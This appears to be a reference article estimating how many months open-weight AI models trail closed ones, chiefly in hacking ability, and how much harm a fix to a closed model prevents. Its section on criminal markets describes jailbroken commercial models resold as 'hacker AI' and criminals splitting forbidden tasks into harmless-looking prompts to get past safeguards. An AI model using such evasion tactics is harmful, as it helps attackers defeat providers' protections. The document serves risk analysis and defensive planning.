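The usual method compares models' scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks, or on an index that combines several benchmarks. An open-weight model's lag is the time between the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high and the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and covering models released between May 2024 and December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, at the start of September. Kimi was therefore 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3, although neither model had changed.

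The second number is measured from the beginning of September to today, so it grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and then it drops. Suppose new weights come out every 90 days and are always 64 days behind at release. The number would climb from 64 to 154 and then fall back to 64, averaging 109. Both "two months behind" (the gap at release) and "three and a half months behind" (the average gap) would then be accurate.

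The first number measures how long a fix to Fable 5.1 would have had its full effect. By this index it was 64 days, and that period has ended even if the second number keeps growing. The second number shows how recent a closed model must be to have no open equivalent yet. Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368, still had none on December 3.

The 64-day wait is the shortest of several. Kimi K3.1 Pro also overtook the original Fable 5, which came out on June 9 and, judging by Raschka's dates, scored between 323 and 337. Fable 5 had gone 148 days without an open-weight equivalent, unless another open-weight model had already passed it. The usual method leaves out this longer wait because it compares Kimi only with the closed model at its own level.

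The lag also depends on which end date is used. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API about twelve days before it published the weights, so counting to the launch would give a lag of 52 days. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check the model's benchmark figures until the weights appeared. During those twelve days, Moonshot could still have changed or withdrawn the model, as the developer of any closed model can.

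Raschka's figures for earlier models show no steady trend. At release, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1, 2026, but a better model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was already available, so Ergo's figure describes American open-weight models more than open-weight models as a whole.

### The published estimates

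*Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists several of the group's measurements of the gap between open-weight and closed models. Some use Epoch AI's general index, which combines many benchmarks, and others cover a single field. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. Another comparison from 2026 used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

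| Estimate | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking tasks | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Private questions | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
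| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly, from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |

CAISI named the closed models that GLM-5.2 resembled, and the months in the table come from subtracting release dates.

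Estimates disagree on whether hacking ability takes longer than general ability to reach open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates a longer lag for hacking than for general ability, while CAISI found a shorter one for GLM-5.2. A year earlier, CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones and found the widest gap in software engineering and hacking.

The trend over time is no clearer. AISI's two figures suggest that open models are catching up faster at hacking, but the comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch AI's general lag went from three months to four, but this is a small change between two averages, and the index also changed in the meantime. In October 2025, Epoch AI described the gap as about 7 points, similar to the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but those two models are less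 than 3 points apart in its May 2026 data.

SemiAnalysis, an AI industry research firm, argues that no single set of benchmarks can track the gap between open and closed models through the whole history of language models. People design each benchmark to distinguish the models of its day, but it stops doing so once models improve enough that nearly all of them score close to the maximum. Lags measured in 2024 and 2026 therefore usually come from different tests.

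The counting rule explains part of the difference between Raschka's two months and the eight to ten months on private benchmarks. The 17-benchmark comparison set a series of thresholds on each test, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open one doing so. If an open model crossed several thresholds at once, the older thresholds could count too, like the 148-day wait for an equivalent to Fable 5. One data point for Kimi K2.5 showed a gap of about ten months, even though the model trailed the best closed ones by less than that.

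### What the hacking tests involved

AISI's July 2026 study used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as breaking a cipher or working out what a program does without its source code. A technical person with little security training could do the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 required ten or more years of experience. Every model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every difficulty level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

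The second kind was a simulated attack on a company network, including the 20-hour exercise that every model had once failed for lack of tokens. That exercise has about 20 machines and 32 steps that an attacker must complete in sequence. AISI ran each model ten times with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models for hacking.

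The "four to seven months" figure combines two lags, four months on short tasks and seven on long ones, rather than giving a margin of error around one number. AISI gives the long tasks less weight because it has fewer of them, and because it can't tell from a stall whether the model lacked a hacking technique or just lost track of a long plan. If GLM-5.2 mostly loses track, a skilled attacker can get it going again and may face a lag closer to four months, while an attacker who wants the model to do everything may have to wait longer.

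CAISI reached its four months for hacking by a different route. It used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the model succeeds with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI then reports ability on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, a model 400 points below it should solve about 9% of them. This method can compare models that haven't all taken the same tests. GLM-5.2 scored similarly to GPT-5.2 in general ability and to Opus 4.6 in hacking.

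Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI tested it together before the weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had finished it in six and seven of ten.

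The other test, ExploitBench, presents a model with 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful attack it can, and it earns partial credit for lesser results such as making the program crash. Kimi K3 scored 32%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The partial credit makes Kimi K3 look closer to doing serious damage than it was. The leading models achieved the worst outcome, an attack that lets the attacker run any code on the target machine, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

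These results measure a distance in skill, and turning them into months requires knowing when a closed model first performed like Kimi K3. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, which puts its closed counterpart in late April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. But CAISI had measured GPT-5.5 at 40.7% on ExploitBench a few weeks before the joint test. So Kimi K3 was probably more than 95 days behind at building exploits, though these scores don't reveal by how much. (The two rounds of testing don't line up perfectly. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the first and 24% in the second.)

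The joint test was preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only some of their usual tests, and they based their overall hacking score for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench alone. One success in ten attempts is also weak evidence, since a model with a true success rate as low as 1% or as high as 40% could plausibly get that result.

A one-in-ten success rate could still be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts are independent, seven give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and a real company might notice the failed attempts before one succeeded.

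Another reason the gap may matter less to misusers than the scores suggest is that the institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards, such as classifiers, switched off. That is the right way to compare abilities, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, ran Kimi K3 on its own machines and found a similar pattern. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on its suite of multi-stage attacks. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026. About half a year later, Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model Irregular had seen do so. It solved nothing in Irregular's hardest suite, which requires finding new vulnerabilities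 in real software. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has broadly held since July, and that K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is now about level with Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks.

### Biology may be different

AISI warns that its hacking results don't support conclusions about other capabilities. This matters most for biology, where misjudging the lag could be very harmful.

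SaferAI put GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web, but this rough estimate doesn't separate the two fields. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions and scored how often it answered and in how much detail, but didn't check whether the answers were right. Its results therefore reflect the model's safeguards and don't show how far it trails closed models in biology. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that includes biology, GLM-5.2 got 91.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 92.9%. Every model scores near the top, so the test shows little difference between them, and a multiple-choice exam is a poor measure of whether a model could help somebody grow a virus.

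Open models may trail closed ones by longer in biology than in hacking, for two reasons. Hacking skill comes with the programming skill that every AI company wants. Also, a computer can check within minutes whether an attack on software works, while a laboratory experiment may take weeks, so developers can train models on far more attempts at hacking. But some of the help a misuser might want is just knowledge, and open models seem to have nearly caught up on that.

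A developer can also deliberately lengthen the lag for one capability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data before publishing its weights. This lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33%, so the removal erased only about a sixth of the improvement. Still, the 64-day lag, which is based on general ability, may be too short for hacking. Developers of open-weight models could do the same for biology, perhaps at less cost, because few of their paying customers need help with dangerous pathogens.

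### Which way the errors point

Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached a given score earlier with unreleased models, so a lag counted from public release may understate their technical lead. This hardly matters for the value of a fix, because people outside the company can't misuse a model before it is available.

Training aimed at public benchmarks also makes the lag look shorter than it is. If a developer trains a model on a test's published questions, or on very similar ones, the model's score rises faster than its usefulness. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, which would make it about two months behind at most. CAISI tested it on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, and found it significantly worse than Opus 4.6, a model more than four months older. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench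 and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, but on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public programming test, they scored 75.3% and 81%.

Closed developers can also practice on public tests, so this error affects the measured lag only to the extent that open developers do it more. The eight-to-ten-month lag on private benchmarks may also be somewhat too long. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a hosting fault can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. OpenAI also had access to part of one private test, which may have helped closed models. Even so, the public and private results differ enough that a short lag measured only on public benchmarks deserves some suspicion.

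When models score near the maximum on a test, their scores can be close even if their abilities are not. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 beat Mythos Preview on one mathematics competition, 97.8% to 95%. The usual method would find no lag behind Mythos Preview if applied to that test alone, even though Mythos Preview was far better at programming and hacking.

Testers can instead overstate the lag if they don't find the prompt, settings or tools that an open model needs to do its best. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them, so the true lag may be a little shorter than its figures.

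A low token limit can make the lag look too short if it holds back the closed model more than the open one, or too long if it does the reverse. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* rates models by the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. GPT-5.3 Codex's result rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the testers reran its failures with 10 million tokens. AISI checked for this distortion by repeating its short-task tests with 50 million tokens and a larger set of 96 tasks, and the open models still matched the same closed ones.

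Comparisons at equal token limits also leave out price. A 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost AISI's testers about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at list prices, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra runs won't help with a step V4-Pro can never do, but they may help a lot with one it does occasionally. The lag may therefore be shorter for someone on a fixed budget than the tests suggest.

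Better software around an open-weight model, like the software Google built for Big Sleep, can shorten the lag after the weights are released, so a model that was slightly too weak in July may be good enough by October. The same software would usually help closed models too, but not with work that their developers now block. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model by itself significantly understates the danger, though Booz Allen sells cyber services, so it has a reason to stress the threat.

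Small errors in a score can make a large difference in months, because closed models arrive in steps. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro 153.5. Gemini 3 Pro was five months older than Kimi and GPT-5 more than eight. A shift of two points either way could therefore change the answer by over three months, and Epoch AI's own range for Kimi ran from 148.4 to 159.3. (The scores of different models probably rise and fall together to some extent, since they share many tests, so the uncertainty about their order is smaller than that range suggests.)

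All these estimates count only the gaps that open models have already closed. AISI said in July that it could not predict from its result whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps in hacking skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. If the next closed model makes a bigger jump than usual, the lag behind it may be longer than any in the table. The lag could also be shorter, for instance if open developers get better at training on the outputs of closed models.

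### The lag that matters for a fix

A developer that blocks a dangerous use of its model needs to know how far open models trail closed ones at that particular use. A general index combines hacking with mathematics, science questions and ordinary programming, so an open model can catch up on average while remaining well behind at the use the developer is worried about, as Kimi K3 did in July. An open model can also be closer at the dangerous use than it is on average, as CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 suggest.

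The size of the gap may depend on which hacking skill is measured. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete exploits on its own, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model that could. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. On Epoch AI's wider hacking index, the same model was six to seven months behind, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Both results can be right, because they measure different things, and a developer that has blocked exploit building should care more about the result for that skill.

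The lag should be measured from the date the closed model with that ability becomes available outside the company. If the model goes first to selected customers and later to the public, there are two possible start dates. Defenders among those customers can begin to prepare on the earlier date, but most misusers have no access until the later one, unless they steal a customer's password.

The lag should be measured up to the point when misusers have weights they can use, which for some of them may be later than publication. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than any home computer has. A criminal group with money can rent suitable machines at once. Someone with only a gaming computer has to wait for a smaller model. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for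 consumer hardware match the best closed ones within a year.

For hacking by people who can rent computers, it is reasonable to plan on open-weight models catching up four to seven months after a closed model's release. The lag is probably closer to four months for attackers skilled enough to guide the model through a long attack.

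## How much harm a fix prevents once open models catch up

A fix has its full effect for only part of the four-to-seven-month lag, because the developer first has to notice the problem and fix it.

### A simple calculation

The formula below puts these pieces together. It is this reference's own illustration, with round numbers that show how the pieces interact, and not an estimate of real harm. It uses these quantities, with all times in months:

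- *d* is the discovery time and *p* is the fix time.
- *L* is the catch-up lag.
- *H* is the period considered.
- *h* is the harm per month that people do through the unfixed model.
- *e* is the share of misuse that the fix stops.
- *s* is the share of that blocked misuse that moves to an open-weight model once one is available.

If *H* is at least as long as both *L* and *d + p*, then

$$\text{harm prevented} = e\,h\,\big[\max(0,\;L-d-p) + (1-s)\,(H-\max(L,\;d+p))\big]$$

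The first term in the brackets is the number of months when the fix works and no open equivalent exists. The second covers the months after both the fix and the open-weight model have arrived, when the fix prevents only the fraction 1 − *s* of the misuse it blocks.

Suppose people would do one unit of harm per month for 12 months without a fix. The developer discovers the problem after two months and takes half a month to fix it. The fix stops 80% of misuse, and 90% of the blocked misuse moves to open-weight models once they catch up.

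If no open-weight model catches up that year, the fix prevents 7.6 of the 12 units of harm. Another 2.5 units happen before the fix works, and 1.9 happen afterward despite it.

If an open-weight model catches up after six months, the fix prevents 3.28 units of harm. It prevents 2.8 units during the three and a half months when it has its full effect. In the remaining six months it prevents only 0.48, from misusers who don't switch to the open model.

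If the lag is three months, the fix prevents 1.12 units of harm. It has its full effect for only two weeks, when it prevents 0.4 units, so most of the harm it prevents would have come from people who don't switch to the open-weight model. If the developer also takes four months to discover the problem, the open-weight model arrives six weeks before the fix, and the fix prevents 0.6 units.

The table shows the units of harm prevented for a wider range of discovery times.

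| Discovery | No open model within the year | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 months | 6.0 | 1.68 | 0.6 |
| After 2 months | 7.6 | 3.28 | 1.12 |
| After half a month | 8.8 | 4.48 | 2.32 |
| Found and fixed before release | 9.6 | 5.28 | 3.12 |

Cutting the discovery time from two months to half a month prevents another 1.2 units in every column. This increases the value of the fix proportionally more when the lag is shorter, by 16% if no open-weight model arrives, 37% with a six-month lag, and more than 100% with a three-month lag.

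Faster discovery helps much less if the fix still comes after the open-weight model. Each month saved is worth 0.8 units before that model arrives but only 0.08 afterward. With a three-month lag, cutting discovery time from four months to two adds only 0.52 units, because most of the time saved falls after the open-weight model arrives.

Lags of four and seven months both seem reasonable for hacking. With a four-month lag, the same fix would prevent 1.84 units of harm, about a quarter of what it would prevent without open-weight competition. With a seven-month lag, it would prevent 4 units, or about half. Two months may also be too optimistic for *d*, which is measured from the model's release. If a criminal starts using a model a month after release and the developer takes four months to notice, *d* is five months.

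### Who can switch to an open model

When the lag is short, the result depends heavily on *s*. With a three-month lag, the fix prevents 0.4 units if all the blocked misuse moves to open-weight models and 4 units if half of it does. Nobody has measured this share. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical study of open-weight releases, lists six unmeasured quantities that a decision to withhold a model depends on, including how long capable attackers need to get an adequate substitute. The 90% above is therefore a guess, and some evidence suggests the share is higher and some suggests it is lower.

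Hardware is the most obvious obstacle to switching. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models, for Kimi K3. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, a newsletter post from the week Anthropic announced Mythos, offers a rough guess that an open-weight model of that size would need around 100 Nvidia H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day. Even a cost several times lower would exclude most individuals.

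Yet AISI found that open-weight models were cheaper to use than closed ones. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

Both findings can be true because AISI used hosting services' advertised prices. A hosting company shares its machines among many customers, so each pays only for the text the model processes for them. The $10,000 that a day on 100 chips might cost would buy about 1,600 of those GLM-5.2 tasks. But a hosting company can see a misuser's requests and close the account, much as the developer of a closed model can. Running the model privately avoids this but costs far more, unless the misuser has enough work to keep the machines busy. A misuser could also look for a host that doesn't check requests.

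Skill is another obstacle. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the largest open-weight models mainly help well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning them takes expertise as well as computing power. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models and so has an interest in the question. It also explains that this obstacle may not last, because one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered version. Ordinary users can then download it without knowing how to make it, though they still need the computing power to run it.

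#### Evidence from criminal markets

Criminals try to buy substitutes for closed models, and sellers often cheat them. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports on a study in which the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University looked at services that sell "hacker AI" on the dark web. The researchers examined the leaked source code of one service, which had more than 4,000 registered users, about 200 of them paying. It ran an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to pose as an AI without restrictions. The model mostly paraphrased public articles about security, and the advertised tools for scanning networks and generating viruses didn't exist.

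Other sellers resell access to closed models. Google found that Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial services. A seller with an equally good open-weight model would have had less reason to use those services, since commercial providers can cut off its accounts.

The security company Check Point also found, in *The Agentic Era Arrives*, that criminals still want closed models. It describes them comparing providers' restrictions, trading advice on avoiding bans, and splitting a forbidden task into prompts that look harmless separately. They also complain that developers ban accounts quickly and that keeping a workaround going costs more than it used to. So at least some misusers respond to a fix by trying to get around it, which suggests that they don't yet find open-weight models good or convenient enough.

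Other reports suggest more switching. Antipov (2026), in *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini*, reported in June that hackers were boycotting the main closed models en masse. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts more than 22 million illicit posts about criminal uses of AI in the first half of 2026 and describes criminals' access to open-source AI as commoditized. Flashpoint sells threat monitoring, so it has an interest in the threat looking large, and counts of posts don't measure successful attacks. Still, the reports make it hard to argue that switching is rare.

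#### Skilled attackers lose less by switching

How much an attacker loses by switching also depends on the software around the model. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* describes attackers who wrote instruction files that turned an ordinary coding agent into a hacking tool. These files mattered more than which model the attackers used, but most people on criminal forums still just typed requests into a chatbot. SANS, a security training organization, similarly argues that good software could already get serious vulnerability research out of models older than Mythos. In its view, Mythos made that work possible with little engineering.

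An attacker who has built such software can connect it to another model and continue, perhaps a bit more slowly. An attacker who needs the model to do everything loses much more. Lawfare made a similar distinction in the summer of 2026, writing that open-weight models were speeding up expert hackers but could not run whole campaigns unaided. The second claim is less certain now that Kimi K3.1 Pro performs about as well as Mythos 5 on some simulated networks.

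Because *s* is a share of harm, it can be high even if few people switch. Suppose a skilled tenth of misusers do 80% of the harm, and they all switch but nobody else does. Then *s* is 0.8. In hacking, a few capable groups can do a great deal of damage, so a high *s* seems more likely than the amateurish "hacker AI" market suggests. In the months after *L*, *s* will also tend to rise as developers publish smaller models that run on cheaper machines.

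### Changing the other assumptions

The calculation assumes constant monthly harm throughout the year, but misuse may grow as people learn what a model can do. If monthly harm instead starts at zero and rises steadily, with the same total of 12 units over the year, the fix prevents 9.2 units rather than 7.6 when no open-weight model arrives, because less of the harm happens before the fix. With a six-month lag, it prevents only 2.7 units rather than 3.28, because more of the harm falls in the months when misusers can switch. With a three-month lag, the figure barely changes, from 1.12 to 1.08.

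The formula also leaves out misusers who switch to another closed model before any open-weight model catches up. This can happen because several other companies' models could find the vulnerabilities that led to the suspension of Fable 5. If half of the blocked misuse moves to rival closed models immediately, the fix prevents 1.4 units instead of 2.8 during the full-effect period in the six-month example. Rivals can fix their models too, so developers can recover some of this loss by sharing what they find.

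If a fault is specific to one model, open-weight models don't share it and *s* is close to zero. The fix then prevents 7.6 units whether an equally capable open-weight model arrives in three months, six months or never. The formula gives a higher figure for OpenAI's reversal of the flattering GPT-4o update, about 11.8 of the 12 units, because the reversal took about five days from the start of the rollout and removed the faulty version completely.

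### A discovery is also a warning

When a developer finds a spreading capability in its closed model, it also learns what open-weight models may soon be able to do. The formula leaves out the value of that warning.

If the developer tells defenders as soon as it discovers the problem, they have *L − d* months to prepare. That is four months in the six-month example and one month in the three-month example. If discovery takes four months and the lag is three, the warning arrives a month after open models catch up. The fix time doesn't affect this, because a developer can warn people before it has a fix.

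A developer can also provide the fix or the warning alone. If it quietly adds a filter, it stops some misuse but warns nobody. Publishing its findings without changing the model warns defenders but does nothing about misuse of the developer's own service.

A warning can prevent more harm than the fix, but only if defenders act on it. In the example with a three-month lag and discovery after two months, the fix prevents 1.12 units of harm. If the warning also leads defenders to complete repairs by the end of the sixth month, and these halve the remaining harm whichever model attackers use, the repairs prevent another 2.76 units in the second half of the year. They would prevent 3 units without the fix, so their benefit hardly depends on it.

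### The case for using the delay

The idea of using the delay to prepare predates the current open-weight models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, based their version on the falling cost of training. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As chips and algorithms improve, more people can afford any given level of performance, and the biggest spenders can afford a higher level than before. So the biggest spenders will usually encounter a dangerous ability first, and others will gain it later.

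Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious users a critical period. During this period, governments could restrict other things an attacker needs, such as synthetic DNA, and leading developers could use their stronger models for defense. But Pilz and colleagues doubt that such defense would always work, since even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. They also expect defense to get harder if progress levels off, because the leaders' advantage would shrink.

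*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes possible preparations. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI ability without changing who has it, and divides adaptation into avoidance, defense and remedy. In its example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff to steal secrets. The company can make employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognize such emails and limit who can open sensitive files (defense), and plant false documents so that stolen files are less useful (remedy).

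To adapt, a society has to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. Bernardi and colleagues warn that this process can stall even when experts know what to do, because too few people understand the danger, institutions lack money or staff, or countries fail to coordinate. Societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking, even after these were widely understood. If open models catch up within a few months, there is very little time for such delays.

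In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner argues against relying on permanent restrictions. A government can track the few companies at the frontier, but the number of people who can reach a fixed level of AI capability keeps growing, so controls that work at first become more invasive and less effective. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land.

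Toner instead proposes treating the delay as an "adaptation buffer" and making the most of it. The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability, which may be before any model has it. Delaying the ability's spread or forecasting it sooner would lengthen the buffer. Fixing a closed model does little to delay the spread, since open-weight developers can still catch up through their own research. Good testing helps people forecast the ability sooner. Toner concedes that the buffer may still be too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking.

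### Will defenders act in time?

Later writers mostly accept that the delay is useful but disagree about how much it can achieve. Interconnects considers a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models a good balance, although recent measurements for hacking put the delay near the bottom of that range or below it. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* supports Toner's side of the argument, pointing out that nuclear controls were enormously costly and were enforceable only because weapons need enriched uranium. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the present as a narrow window for preparation but argues that preparing must not replace efforts to govern the models themselves.

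*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) raises the concern that if AI systems accelerate AI research, society may fall further behind in adapting to new AI abilities. Even if open models stayed six months behind closed ones, defenders might have to prepare for several new dangers in that time instead of one.

Commey's model shows how much depends on the defenders' speed. It treats preparation as a race in which defenders finish at an average rate *μ* and attackers obtain a substitute at an average rate *λ*, with both finishing times random. If the developer never publishes the weights itself, the chance that the defenders finish first is

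$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}$$

Suppose defenders need 4.8 months on average, Commey's illustrative figure. They win 56% of the time if attackers need six months on average, and 38% of the time if attackers need three. If defenders need two years, they win only 11% of the time against three-month attackers, however long the closed developer withholds its weights. Each result is for a single defender, and a country has thousands of hospitals, water companies and small businesses that may need very different amounts of time.

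Finding flaws faster doesn't necessarily help defenders fix them faster. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* observes that since April 2026, new models have sped up finding vulnerabilities but not fixing them. Publishing a fix can also help attackers until users install it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases before the updates reached users. The attacks cost about $1,000 each.

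Restricting a model can also slow down defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 intrusion, it first tried closed models from commercial providers, but these would not process the real attack commands in the logs. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Commey argues that restriction gives capable attackers an advantage if they can get a substitute sooner than ordinary defenders can. Open release isn't necessarily the better choice, because it also helps opportunists who would never have found a substitute. But a developer adding a filter should count the defensive work it blocks as a harm.

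A developer can reduce this drawback by giving defenders access that it denies to everyone else. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, writes that this could turn the lag into an advantage, but that someone has to decide who counts as a defender. A volunteer who maintains a small program that thousands of companies rely on is harder to identify than a large software company, and may never apply.

There is little evidence so far on whether such preparation works. Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to make society more resilient to AI as "uneven and largely untested". The value of the warning in the example above is therefore even less certain than the value of the fix.

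### What a short lag means for testing

The shorter *L* is compared with *d + p*, the less a developer can rely on fixing a problem later. In the example, a fix that arrives after the open-weight model prevents only 8% of the harm from then on. For that ability, the developer should be almost as cautious about release as if it could never withdraw the model.

Finding and fixing the problem before release would prevent another 2 units of harm in each of the main examples. With no open-weight model, the total prevented rises from 7.6 to 9.6, a useful but modest gain. With a three-month lag, it rises from 1.12 to 3.12. Testing before release also gives defenders at least the full length of the lag to prepare, if the developer tells them what it found.

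Fixing the problem before release rather than after gains less when the lag is very short, because misusers will soon have the ability anyway. With a lag of one month, fixing it before release prevents 1.68 units and fixing it after two and a half months prevents 0.76. The gain is 0.92 units, less than half as large as before. This partly supports releasing the model without waiting for a fix. But the warning matters more when defenders have so little time, and a single month of misuse could do very severe harm in some cases, as with biological weapons.

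A developer with limited time for testing should therefore concentrate on capabilities that spread to other models, particularly those where open-weight models are close behind and the harm would be hard to repair. It can rely more on fixing model-specific faults, such as flattery, after release, as long as they don't do serious harm in the first few days. It should also repeat the relevant tests whenever it changes a model's training, tools or form of release, as Tse and colleagues recommend, since an old result may no longer apply.

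Developers of open-weight models have to do all this testing in advance. Tse and colleagues argue that they should treat an ability as dangerous at a lower level than a closed developer would, and should test what a model can do after someone has removed its safeguards. They cite Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of how to gain time. Z.ai first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

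## Copying a closed model's abilities from its outputs

Open-weight developers can catch up partly by distilling a closed model, which means training their own model on its answers. If distillation works well, open models catch up sooner, so a fix to the closed model is fully effective for less time.

AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The disputes in 2026 were about developers who allegedly used false accounts to collect another company's outputs, against its terms of service.

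### How distillation works

In distillation, one model, the student, is trained on answers from another, the teacher. The student's developer first chooses prompts that call for the abilities it wants, such as fixing bugs in a large program. It sends them to the teacher through the ordinary service and saves the answers, ideally with the teacher's written reasoning. Then it filters the answers, for example by running the code and discarding programs that fail. Finally, it trains the student to produce the remaining answers when given the same prompts.

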